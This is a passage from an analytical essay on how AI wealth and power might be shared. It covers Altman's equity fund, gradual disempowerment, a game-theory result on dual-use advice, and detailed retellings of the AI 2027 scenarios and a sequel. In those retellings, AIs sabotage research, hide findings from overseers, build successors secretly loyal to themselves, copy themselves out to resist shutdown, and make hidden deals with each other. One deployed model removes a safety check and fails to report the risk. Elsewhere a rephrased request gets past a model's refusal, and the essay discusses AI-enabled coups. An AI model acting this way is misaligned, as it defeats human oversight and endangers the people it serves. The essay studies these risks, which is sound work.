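His most detailed plan for sharing wealth is older. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would pay it 2.5% of their market value every year in newly issued shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would distribute both to every citizen over 18. He estimated what each adult would receive ten years later:

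| Step | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Value of US companies in 2021 | $50 trillion | Altman's estimate |
| Value of private land, without buildings | $30 trillion | Altman's estimate |
| Both together after ten years | $160 trillion | Assumes that both double |
| After the tax pushes prices down | $136 trillion | Assumes a fall of 15% |
| One year's tax | $3.4 trillion | 2.5%, the rate he chose |
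| Payment per adult | $13,600 | Assumes 250 million adults |

Altman gives the result as about $13,500. Of the $13,600, about $8,500 would arrive as shares and $5,100 as cash.

The assumption about growth matters most. If companies and land didn't grow in value, the payment would be $6,800. Altman says companies have at least doubled in value per decade on average over the past century, but land has grown more slowly than he assumes. He also counts every company in the $50 trillion, although the tax would exempt those below the threshold.

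A fall of only 15% looks optimistic. If buyers want a 5% return, they will pay $100 for a plot of land that earns $5 a year in rent. With an annual tax of 2.5% of the price, the rent has to cover 7.5% of the price, so buyers will pay only about $67, a fall of one third. With a fall of that size, each adult would receive about $10,700. The fall would be smaller if buyers accepted a lower return, but Altman gives no calculation for his 15% figure.

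To soften the change, Altman would introduce the full 2.5% rate only after GDP had grown by 50%. By his account, growth of that size took 13 years before 2019. At that pace, a law passed in 2021 would reach the full rate in 2034. The payment would arrive within ten years only if AI made the economy grow faster, as he expects.

Even the full $13,600 wouldn't replace most people's wages. Paying every adult $40,000 at the same rate would require $400 trillion of taxable wealth, five times the total in 2021. Altman thinks the money would buy much more by then, because AI and robots would make goods cheap. He imagines the price of everything, including housing, halving every two years. After ten years, $13,600 would buy what $435,000 buys today.

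But land doesn't get cheaper when robots do the work, and Altman's calculation assumes that its price doubles. In his example, robots build an inexpensive house "on land you already own". Food and furniture could therefore cost a tenant almost nothing while rent takes most of the payment.

Someone also has to value the taxed assets each year. Delmotte (2024) objects to wealth taxes in general because the authorities lack the information to know an asset's market price until its owner sells it. This is a minor problem for publicly traded companies, whose shares trade every day. For land, Altman suggests reassessing a whole district whenever sale prices there differ too much from the official estimates. Large private companies are harder to value, and he would let their tax build up for a limited number of years until they went public.

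The fund would pay only Americans, so a call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American company's AI would receive nothing.

OpenAI still supports the general idea. OpenAI (2026) includes tax modernisation and public wealth funds in its public policy agenda, and *Our principles* says that governments may need to consider new economic models. Neither gives a rate or an amount.

### Who could make the owners pay?

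Altman expects the fund to be so popular that politicians who support it will win elections. He worries that voters might keep raising their own payments, so he suggests a constitutional amendment to limit the tax. That would protect owners from voters, but the greater danger may be that owners stop paying once the economy no longer needs the voters.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. But a *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue, can more easily ignore most of its citizens, because it doesn't need their taxes and can use that income to keep the elite and the army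 loyal.

AI could put every government in that position. If AI companies produced most of the wealth and paid most of the taxes, and machines did the policing, a government would lose little by ignoring its people. People could still vote, but officials would increasingly rely on AI to write laws, advise on them and carry them out. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, no AI has to disobey its operator for this to happen. Competition could drive companies and states to replace people, because those that keep people in charge fall behind. As in Alexander's lake example, competition makes everyone give something up, in this case human influence. If this argument is right, aligning every AI would not be enough to preserve that influence.

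A fund like Altman's could make this worse, because people would depend on the government's payments instead of the government depending on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution only shifts the burden, because people who have lost their economic power must rely entirely on the state to treat them well. The AI companies would also have more and more money to lobby for a lower tax rate. They could outbid people for land and energy, so even a payment that never fell might stop covering the rent.

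The best reply is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that reinforces the decline and leave out feedback that would slow it. They describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in real societies people organise, and their opponents organise against them. People also react to what they expect. If customers believe their bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of losing their jobs could lead people to protest in the streets years before AI was able to replace them. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

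The timing makes this a strong reply. A general strike would hurt any government today but would achieve nothing in an economy that ran without workers, so people would need to win their protections while they can still strike. Norway offers some hope that such protections can last. It was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although its government still needs Norwegian workers and soldiers.

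Alaska's oil dividend is a less encouraging example. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans could vote, strike and sue, and they still didn't get the full dividend. Jedlička is right that nothing guarantees a smooth decline, but opposition can fail, and it is more likely to fail as people's work becomes less valuable.

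Paying people partly in shares, as Altman proposes, might protect them better than cash alone would. If the shares carried votes and nobody sold any, citizens would own about 22% of each company through the fund after ten years, and more than half after 28. They could then replace the managers without working for the company. But people who needed money for rent would sell their shares, probably to people who were already rich. Shareholders' votes also count only if courts enforce them, and courts depend on the police, who might have been replaced by machines by then.

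### The same advice for attackers and defenders

Wide access also gives powerful AI to people who want to hurt others. If a billion people have an AI that obeys them, and one in a million wants to commit mass murder, a thousand would-be mass murderers have an expert assistant. *Our principles* acknowledges that very capable models could make it easier to create a new pathogen and that models are getting better at hacking.

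An AI often can't tell a harmful request from a harmless one. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy by talking to her, and it declined. When they wrote instead that a coworker might try to do this to them, and asked what strategies to watch for, it gave them a list with examples, which a bully could get by asking the same question.

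Mattsson and colleagues then asked whether a cleverer AI could find advice that helps only the victim. They modeled the problem as a *zero-sum game*, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Suppose a museum has one guard and two rooms. A burglar can take $3 million from the vault or $1 million from the gallery, but he gets nothing if he picks the guarded room. The guard's best plan is to choose at random each night, protecting the vault three times out of four. The burglar then expects $750,000 from either room. The burglar's best plan is to choose at random too, trying the vault one time in four, which earns him $750,000 on average wherever the guard stands.

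Anyone can solve this game with a pencil. In a game with thousands of rooms, finding either plan from scratch may take more computing power than the two sides have. But once the burglar knows the guard's best plan, he can normally work out his own by solving a set of simultaneous equations, which computers do easily. The researchers prove that, if the attacker can solve such equations and is at least as good at computing as the defender, an AI can't meet all three of these conditions:

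- *It is as helpful as possible.* In every game, the defender learns enough to work out her best plan.
- *It isn't as harmful as possible.* In at least one game, the attacker doesn't learn enough to work out his.
- *It can't tell who is asking.* The attacker and the defender get the same advice.

The proof is that the attacker sees the advice that was enough for the defender to work out her plan, so he can work it out too, and then work out his own from it. This happens in every game, which breaks the second condition.

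The result is narrower than it sounds because it counts as harm any help that lets the attacker calculate his best plan, even if he takes no more as a result. If the museum follows its own best plan, the burglar expects $750,000 whichever room he tries, so his calculation gains him nothing. The calculation matters more against museums that never asked for advice. The theorem also covers only perfect help in every game. A slightly less helpful AI might be much safer, but Mattsson and colleagues say that this model makes it hard to measure how much help one would have to give up.

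In some games, the AI can choose what to reveal so that it helps only the defender. Suppose there are four equally likely situations. In two of them, only the defender's choice affects who wins, and in the other two, only the attacker's does. If the AI always announces the situation, each side wins the two it controls, so the defender wins half the time, as she would without any advice. If the AI announces only the defender's two situations, she wins both and still has an even chance in the others, so she wins three quarters of the time. A real-life equivalent is advice that only a potential victim can use, such as how to back up files.

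A helpful AI can also make things worse for defenders. In another of the paper's examples, half of the defenders are strong and half are weak, and the attacker can't tell them apart. He makes a minor attack on everyone, which leaves each defender with a payoff of 2. If a helpful AI publicly confirms which defenders are strong, the attacker leaves those alone. But he then knows the others are weak, so he launches a major attack on them. Strong defenders get 3 and weak ones get −10, an average of −3.5.

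### Refusals, vetted users and stronger defences

OpenAI faced the conflict between access and misuse in September 2026, when it classified its GPT-6 Astra model as the first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, but OpenAI said in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that it plans to expand access through a programme called Daybreak. These limits are the kind of trade-off Altman described in April, when he wrote that OpenAI might sometimes have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

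This decision fits the theorem's three conditions well. OpenAI checks who the testers are, so it can give them more help, and it gives everyone else less. The decision doesn't prove the theorem, though, since any cautious company might have done the same.

Refusals are the simplest protection, and they stop people who don't know how to disguise a request. They also turn away a hospital technician who needs to understand an attack on her network. Competition pushes companies to refuse less, because customers prefer an AI that helps them. Refusals are also much weaker when wide availability includes letting people download a model, since they can retrain it to comply.

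Checking users lets the AI give full help to some of them. OpenAI supports expanding "trusted access" to AI tools for cyber defence. An AI could also ask questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an attacker. But attackers can lie, and Mattsson and colleagues point out that one could behave well for several conversations to get valuable advice later. How well the checks work depends on what the company can verify and how hard it is to pretend. The checks also require companies to collect more information about their users and give companies the power to decide who is trustworthy. A large bank will probably pass more easily than a village clinic or a dissident. Some inequality may be unavoidable for a while, but it falls far short of giving everyone the best AI.

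Defenders can also use the AI first. *Our principles* proposes using new models quickly to secure important infrastructure and open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. This works best with software, because a programmer who fixes a flaw can send the repair to millions of computers almost for free. A few months' head start could therefore help a lot, although many owners are slow to install updates. The approach works less well against disease. Altman recommends defences that don't depend on knowing which pathogen will appear. Cleaner indoor air would be one example, but people have to install air filters building by building, and an attacker needs only one pathogen.

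Together these protections could make wide access much safer, especially for software. They would also leave access uneven as long as a model's strongest abilities were dangerous, and a superintelligence might always have some dangerous abilities.

### Testing access and ownership

Altman promises cheap goods, a share of the wealth for everyone, protection from misuse, and power spread among many people. These outcomes depend to different degrees on the premise that people can delegate their other problems to an aligned superintelligence.

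If alignment is only partial, cheap goods would mostly survive, because they depend more on capable machines and a working market than on machines with perfect values. The fund could survive too, because it relies on tax law, share prices and land assessors. Protection from misuse would suffer most. Altman warns that a small misalignment can do a great deal of harm when multiplied by hundreds of millions of users. He trusts society to adapt because it contains so many different people, but if they all use the same model, a fault in it will affect all of them at once.

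Some AIs might also be aligned while others are not. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Altman blog on post-AGI world* asks what protects someone with a cheap, friendly AI from a much more powerful one that tries to take their resources. Giving everyone an equal compute budget wouldn't help much if a hostile company or state had a million times as much computing power. Most people would need an army or police force with stronger AI than their own, so they would again rely on a government.

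When people disagree about what AI should do, wide access has an advantage over a single guardian because each person can use AI for their own aims. But they still have to share the rules that limit everyone. Free choice isn't neutral either. In the dispute over ageing, letting each person decide is Omar's first choice and Ines's last. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that AI may change the values by which people later judge it. If hundreds of millions of people talk to an AI every day, it will influence what they collectively want, and it could come to look better aligned simply because they had grown used to it. The fund would handle disagreement fairly well because voters could change the rate within the constitutional limits, though changing those limits would be much harder.

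A single holder of superintelligence would do the most damage to Altman's plan, because people can have access to a superintelligence without controlling it. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business decisions*, he contrasts a few powerful companies with millions of empowered users and doesn't mention a market with many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain the central provider and still claim to be spreading power. A billion people might use its superintelligence every day, but the company could raise the price, change what the AI will do, or cut off a country.

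Goods might stay cheap even then, because a holder with almost unlimited production would give up little by sharing it. The fund would be at greater risk, because no tax collector could make the holder hand over 2.5% of its shares if it could use its superintelligence to seize power. Even without a seizure, a government that relied on the same system for its police, its army and most of its revenue would have little power to demand payment.

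## A committee holds the aligned AI: the slowdown ending of AI 2027

Altman wants superintelligence to be cheap and widely available. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025) describes a world where ten to twenty people control it and everyone else depends on their decisions. Scott Alexander, who argued for a Gardener, is one of its five authors. The scenario follows AI from 2025 onwards, almost month by month, and has two endings. In the race ending, misaligned AI kills nearly everybody. In the slowdown ending, people stay in charge of an aligned superintelligence, poverty ends and the Chinese dictatorship falls.

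The endings diverge in October 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, relies on its best model, Agent-4, for its AI research. Its safety team suspects Agent-4 of sabotaging some of that work, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which has to decide whether to slow down.

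### From a 6–4 vote to a world government

The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 use to communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. Researchers then question isolated copies from earlier weeks, which contradict one another. They discover that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read an AI's internal workings and was hiding this so that it could make the next model loyal to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down.

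The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, but researchers would notice any serious plot. They change its training, read its thoughts to see which of the intended goals took hold, and try again. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. Safer-2 checks the less readable Safer-3, which designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, by April. AIs have written most of the tests that Safer-4 passes, and the researchers have no way of discovering a mistake before it is too late.

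OpenBrain loses its lead as a result, because Safer-1 speeds up AI research only twentyfold, while Agent-4 could speed it up seventyfold. The President therefore uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him power over private industry, to close the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

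The heads of those companies join the committee, which now has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules. The committee's orders outrank those of any individual leader. Every member can read the records of everyone else's conversations with the AI, so nobody can use it to plot in secret.

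DeepCent can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick alignment method that doesn't work. Its new model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and hides it. In July 2028, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and asks what Safer-4 will offer. The American side is stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 would also let Safer-4 replace China's government in return for a few percent more. Safer-4 reports the whole bargain to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the peace treaty that conceals the bargain.

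The Vice President wins the November election. In 2029, robots and fusion power become common, medicine cures many diseases, and a basic income and foreign aid end poverty. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China. The government tries to suppress them, but its own AI sabotages the effort. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup that the two superintelligences have been planning for years leads to elections. Similar events follow elsewhere, and countries join a federal world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

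| Step | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|
| The committee votes to slow down | Luck, because the leak came in time and two changed votes would have reversed the result |
| Researchers catch Agent-4 | Human skill, and luck that its isolated copies couldn't coordinate their lies |
| Safer-2, Safer-3 and Safer-4 are aligned | The AIs' ability, since they do most of the research, and luck, since nobody can check the last step |
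| No member takes secret control of the AI | The members' goodwill, helped by fear of each other and by AI thoughts that people can read |
| The superintelligences agree on a treaty | The AIs' ability, and luck that DeepCent-2 wants so little on Earth |
| Both main parties get equal help from AI in the election | The committee's goodwill, helped by the threat of whistleblowers |
| Cures and cheap goods arrive | The AIs' ability |
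| Poor people receive a share | The goodwill of the people in power |
| China's government falls without bloodshed | The AIs' ability, and DeepCent-2's willingness to betray Beijing |
| A world government forms | The AIs' ability, with the committee's goodwill deciding whom it serves |

The superintelligence produces the wealth and the treaty, but the committee decides who benefits. Its members include the President and several of his allies but few supporters of his opponent. Even the two major parties get equal treatment only because the committee chooses to promise it, and it makes no such promise to smaller parties.

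### The same treaty in both endings

An AI called Consensus-1 enforces the treaty in the slowdown ending, and an AI of the same name appears in the race ending. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 design the slowdown version together. Its first duty is to enforce their bargain, whatever anyone later orders and however anyone tries to retrain it. Both countries replace chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1, but they don't need to replace them all. Once Consensus-1 has most of the computing power on both sides, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

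In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to Agent-4. That successor and its Chinese counterpart propose Consensus-1, an AI supposedly designed to help both countries flourish. Consensus-1 inherits the goals of the two misaligned AIs instead, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

Until then, the two worlds look much the same to the people in them. In both, the economy booms, new medicines arrive every week, displaced workers are content, politicians become unusually generous, and the two countries celebrate the end of their arms race. A misaligned superintelligence that needs people's cooperation for a while has good reason to cure their diseases, so a citizen who judged the AI by its results would trust it in both worlds and be right in only one.

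Even the good version of Consensus-1 has a fault, because nobody can change the deal. The treaty locks in a bargain between two AIs, only one of which was working for people. Beijing doesn't know the real terms. The White House does, but a later president who regretted giving part of space to a misaligned AI couldn't order Consensus-1 to take it back.

### What the writers say about their own ending

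Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they went back to the same vote and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They found this ending harder to write because they had to reach a good result from a bad starting position. They think slowing down is better than racing, but they don't recommend the ending as a plan, and they call its assumptions about alignment optimistic. They say it also requires, among other things, luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles".

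The AI Futures Project has since moved away from this ending. Its later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), departs from the story when OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group recommended a verified slowdown by the US and China, partly to keep power from concentrating in a few companies and countries.

The committee can't hold all the hard power and leave elections alone indefinitely. *AI 2027* discusses what happens when people realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. Members who prefer to share power could alert Congress or the press, and if the committee were split, the AIs wouldn't all be working for one side. Control might then pass to Congress and eventually to the public. But other members may have no moral objection to keeping power. Some may have committed crimes while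 gaining it, and would fear exposure if anyone else could use a superintelligent investigator. The AI could also offer them a plan for keeping power with almost no risk of failure, perhaps even a peaceful one. *AI 2027* treats both outcomes as plausible, but suggests that the real struggle would probably be over by 2028 because Safer-4 would have predicted it.

The forum post *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario's endings as human extinction or "an irreversible concentration of power". That is more definite than the original, which leaves open whether the committee gives up control. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues say they would count it as subverting democracy if the committee hid its power behind lies and permanently denied people access to honest superintelligent AI. By 2029 the committee has gone some way towards that. The public version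 of Safer-4 has secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. The adviser on everyone's phone tries to be honest "except on certain topics". During the campaign, the Vice President avoids explaining who controls the AIs. These could all be temporary measures during a dangerous year, but nobody outside the committee could tell whether they were.

### Why a ruler with obedient AI needs nobody else

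In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. They had the heads of the army and the KGB on their side, but their special forces wouldn't storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters depended on other people to carry out their orders.

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, and any of them can refuse an order. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection. If machines do the work of the soldiers and officials, a very small group could take over a country without persuading anybody else to help.

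*AI 2027* describes several ways someone could use the AI to seize power. The simplest is a military coup. Once an army of drones and robots is stronger than the human army, whoever commands the AI that pilots it can defeat soldiers who refuse to take part. A slower way is through politics. Someone with the only superintelligent adviser could win every negotiation by a small margin, or let rivals use the same adviser after secretly instructing it to give them bad advice. The country might keep holding elections, but the AI could predict the results because it had shaped everyone's opinions.

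Someone also has to gain control of the AI. A few executives and security staff could give it *secret loyalties* by training it to work for them while appearing to obey the company and the government. It could then build the same loyalties into its successors until they were running most of the country. A chief executive might not have to break the law. If the rules require the AI to obey him, he can order it to make the next model loyal to him personally.

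A ruler who succeeded would be very hard to remove. He could replace the supporters who helped him, so they could not force him to reward them or stop him by withdrawing their support. Many dictatorships have ended when the dictator died, but if medicine slows ageing as much as Amodei hopes, this ruler might live for centuries.

The plan also puts the ruler at risk. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI and can't easily have people supervise it. If the AI is misaligned, it can keep the power for itself. This risk may deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could cause the AI takeover that alignment research was supposed to prevent.

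### Obedience lowers one risk and raises another

The better an AI obeys, the more its holder can do with it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a resulting trade-off between the two risks in its title, using "aligned" to mean intent-aligned. An AI superior to people at all mental work may take power from humanity if it isn't aligned, because power helps with almost any goal. But aligning it lets the people who control it use it to subjugate everyone else. This kind of misuse requires a fair amount of success at alignment, because they couldn't do it with an AI that ignored their orders.

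Some philosophers doubt that a misaligned AI would go so far. Sharadin argues that taking over the world has downsides, and that a moderate amount of power may serve most goals about as well. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss this argument and reply that the downsides would be very small for a vastly superior AI, and that some goals have no natural limit. An AI that wants to maximise pleasure, for example, can always use more power, unlike one that just wants to have fun tonight. Their reply seems right for goals without limits, though nobody knows how likely an AI is to have such a goal.

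Suppose a disobedient superintelligence has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the holder of an obedient one has a 20% chance of abusing it disastrously. If the AI has an even chance of being obedient, the total risk is half of 60% plus half of 20%, or 40%. Alignment research that raises the chance of obedience to 90% cuts the risk to 24%, but 18 of those 24 points come from the holder, and even perfect obedience would leave a risk of 20%. If the holder of an obedient AI were as dangerous as a disobedient one, making the AI obedient wouldn't reduce the total risk.

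The calculation treats dictatorship and extinction as equally bad, but extinction may be worse because it leaves no one to recover. People can survive under a dictator, and some dictatorships have eventually ended.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the trade-off is avoidable because some approaches to alignment needn't make misuse easier, although many current ones plausibly do. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses an approach that doesn't make misuse easier when it has Safer-1 reason in readable English so that the company can catch misaligned plans. This also exposes an AI secretly loyal to one of the executives, because the AI would have to reason about that loyalty in English too. It helps only while people can follow the AI's reasoning, and by Safer-4 they no longer can.

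### The case for trusting the holder

People who worry less about a single holder can point out that the holder could be generous while giving up very little. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI could produce enough to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine growth accelerating about thirtyfold. An economy that now doubles every 20 years would then double roughly every eight months and be a thousand times larger in under seven years. World output today is about $14,000 per person. If the holder kept 99% of the larger economy's output and divided the remaining 1% equally among everyone else, each person would receive about $140,000 a year.

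Whoever controls the AI therefore wouldn't have to be unusually generous. Most people would give up 1% of an enormous fortune to end world poverty, and someone who controlled the AI and cared only slightly about strangers could do more good than every charity in history.

But this argument covers only things that get cheaper as the economy grows. It doesn't cover a fair election, in which the holder could still lose everything, or a free press. Land doesn't get cheaper either, so in the slowdown ending flats in Manhattan become even harder to afford, though everyone has enough. And a holder who wishes people well may want them to follow his religion or stop eating meat, and would have the power to make them.

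A committee should be safer than one person because its members can stop each other. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of being willing to end democracy. A single ruler then has a 20% chance of ending it. On a committee of ten that decides by majority, at least six members have to be willing, and the chance of that is about 0.6%. If the committee shrinks to three members, two are enough, and the chance rises to about 10%.

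The real protection is probably weaker, since the members don't decide independently. The President brings his allies, and people who reach such a committee have usually spent years seeking power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also find it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. This is consistent with the claim that most people wish others well, since a person can believe that everyone deserves a good life and that nobody else is fit to provide it.

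The holder's character would matter much less if the AI refused to help with a power grab. *AI 2027* makes a good argument that this is possible, because a developer who can align AI to a particular person can very likely align it to the rule of law too. Military AI could refuse to take part in coups. In a constitutional crisis, it could follow its best reading of the law or leave the matter to human soldiers. AIs that do AI research could refuse to secretly alter future models' loyalties. Developers could also publish the principles by which the AI gives political advice, give many groups access to the same abilities, and let people use the most powerful ones only while many others watched.

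I expect such refusals to stop a lone plotter far more often than a united committee. In the slowdown ending, the Spec tells AIs not to assist with *unapproved* attempts to change the goals of future AIs. The committee approves the changes, so it can remove the rule if its members agree. A law-abiding AI has a similar weakness if its holder also controls the legislature and can change the law. The refusals would therefore have to apply even to the people who write the AI's rules, and those people would have to accept this before they knew how much power they were giving up. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise think that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion.

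### The ending with a selfish committee

Suppose everything in the slowdown ending happens as before up to the arrival of Safer-4, but the committee's members care only about their own safety, wealth and position. They are indifferent to what happens to anyone else, though not cruel. Safer-4 obeys them as well as it did in the original ending.

| Good outcome | With a selfish committee |
|---|---|
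| People keep control of a superintelligence | Survives, but the people are the members |
| Peace with China | Survives, because a war would endanger the members |
| New cures | Survive, because the members want them too and sharing them costs little |
| Basic income and foreign aid | Uncertain, because they cost little but the members gain little by paying |
| Fair elections | Survive only as a show |
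| Honest advice from AI | Survives on subjects that don't threaten the committee |
| Democracy in China | A puppet government takes its place |
| A federal world government | Keeps its name but takes the committee's orders |
| Wide ownership of resources in space | Disappears, because the members keep them |

Ordinary people can count on the cures more than on the other gains. Once a treatment exists, a machine can produce another dose for almost nothing, and even a selfish committee member would want other people treated to avoid catching their diseases. But the committee could also use medicine as a reward. If an anti-ageing drug needed a new dose every year, the members could withhold it from their critics, and very few people would then criticise them.

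The basic income is less secure than its low cost suggests, because the committee doesn't need people's cooperation. It can fake the votes, automate the work and send robots to deal with riots. The committee might keep paying out of habit or because its members enjoy being popular, but nobody could object effectively if it stopped.

China would lose its chance of democracy without any change in the AI's abilities. Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 had already discussed a puppet state as an option. The protests, the drones and the bloodless coup could all happen as in the original. The only difference would be that the elections afterwards were a sham, which foreign observers might not notice.

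The committee might not last either. If ten members share everything equally, each has 10%. Six of them could expel the other four and raise their shares to about 17%. Four of those six could then do the same and get 25% each, then three of the four could get 33%, and two of the three could get half. Even a selfish member who thinks ahead may refuse to join the first purge and keep to the original rules, since the next purge could remove her. The shared records also make a purge harder to organise. But they help only while everyone can read them, and the first faction to gain private access to Safer-4 would no longer need the others' consent.

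## Some superintelligences aligned and others not

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain switches off its misaligned model, Agent-4, which doesn't resist. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, has since admitted that this is a flaw, because a model that clever would probably resist. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from around the start of 2026, Agent-4 does resist. OpenBrain also has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind. The scenario leads to one superhuman AI that is aligned and two that aren't.

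### Three companies a month apart

In spring 2027, all three companies rush to sell their models. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update the software in its drug dispensers. The model removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die of overdoses. Its records show that it had identified the risk but did not report it. NeuroMorph then raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain uses 3%. Elaris, which wants a reputation for reliability, keeps its model reasoning in readable text for longer than its rivals do. It ends up with Elara-3, the only leading model that turns out to be aligned.

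The scenario's main author thinks that having more companies raises both the chance that somebody builds an aligned AI and the chance that somebody builds a misaligned one. Suppose each company has a 30% chance of building an aligned AI. With one company, there is no chance of a mixture. With three companies that succeed or fail independently, there is a 66% chance that at least one AI is aligned, a 97% chance that at least one isn't, and a 63% chance of a mixture. Real companies copy each other's methods, so they would succeed or fail together more often than this, but a mixture is still a likely result of a close race.

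### A shutdown order that comes too late

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to catch it, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. DeepCent, the Chinese company that receives the copy, has its own misaligned model, later called Deep-2. The two AIs agree to work together.

When a leaked memo makes the suspicions about Agent-4 public, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has removed the worst evidence from its records and draws attention to everything odd Elara-3 has done, so the human experts can't be sure which AI to believe. The President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down anyway. But the stolen copy in China secretly sends copies of itself to servers around the world before DeepCent freezes it too.

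In November, Agent-4 publishes itself online and offers to help dozens of governments resist American domination. Over a dozen countries start using it, including Russia, India and Brazil, and some let it aim their drones and missiles. It also helps criminals, which makes governments more eager for its help with policing. It gets a few terrorist groups to start making viruses.

The United States has to compete for support. It offers other countries 15% of its AI computing power if they let American inspectors into their large data centres, and it gives its closest allies limited votes on the committee that oversees its AI. The committee in *AI 2027* never has to make such an offer. The United States, which holds the aligned AI, shares some power because it faces a dangerous rival, and it might not have done so out of good intentions alone.

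In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that they might use nuclear weapons if American AI development continues. Elara-3 persuades the US not to escalate. Agent-4 and Deep-2 had hoped a world war would give them a chance to take over. They now doubt they can start one, so they offer Elara-3 a deal.

| Party | Share of the resources in space | What it gets on Earth |
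|---|---|---|
| Deep-2 | 50% | Nothing, and it doesn't want anything |
| Agent-4 | 25% | Nothing, and it doesn't want anything |
| Elara-3, on behalf of the US and its allies | 25% | Control |

A new AI enforces the deal, as in the slowdown ending, and a public arms control treaty conceals it. For the first few months, countries have to switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power, which badly damages the economy. By 2029, everyone has a basic income and scientists have developed fusion power. Later, Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese government and other dictatorships, which discover too late that the AIs they trusted have betrayed them. Countries join a world government led by the US.

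### Why the stronger side got less

Agent-4 and Deep-2 got three quarters of space even though they would probably have lost a war. Shortly before the drone attack, they put their chance of taking over at 10%. If they cared only about how much they expected to control, any deal that gave the two of them more than about 10% of everything was therefore better than fighting.

Elara-3 had much more to lose. It didn't want people to die, and like the people it represented, it preferred a smaller certain gain to a gamble. Suppose humanity values a quarter of space 95% as much as all of it, because even a quarter is far more than people could use for a very long time. If all of space is worth 100, a deal for a quarter is worth 95. A war with a 90% chance of winning everything is worth 90, and less once Elara-3 counts the people who would die.

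Under these assumptions, both sides would have preferred a split to a war as long as the misaligned AIs got between 10% and 75%. The misaligned AIs got 75%. The numbers are invented, but a negotiator who cares about the hostages really is in a weaker position than one who doesn't. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this weakness if the other side is intelligent enough to exploit it.

Elara-3 doesn't have to keep a false story consistent, and Americans come to trust it, so it gets most of the country's computing power and overtakes its rivals. But Agent-4 can break laws and hurt people whenever that helps, while Elara-3 has to ask permission before it does anything important.

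The aligned AI can therefore keep people alive, prevent a war and tell its own government the truth, but it can't get back what it has signed away. It also doesn't represent everybody, because it answers to the US, and countries outside the American alliance have no one on their side in the negotiations.

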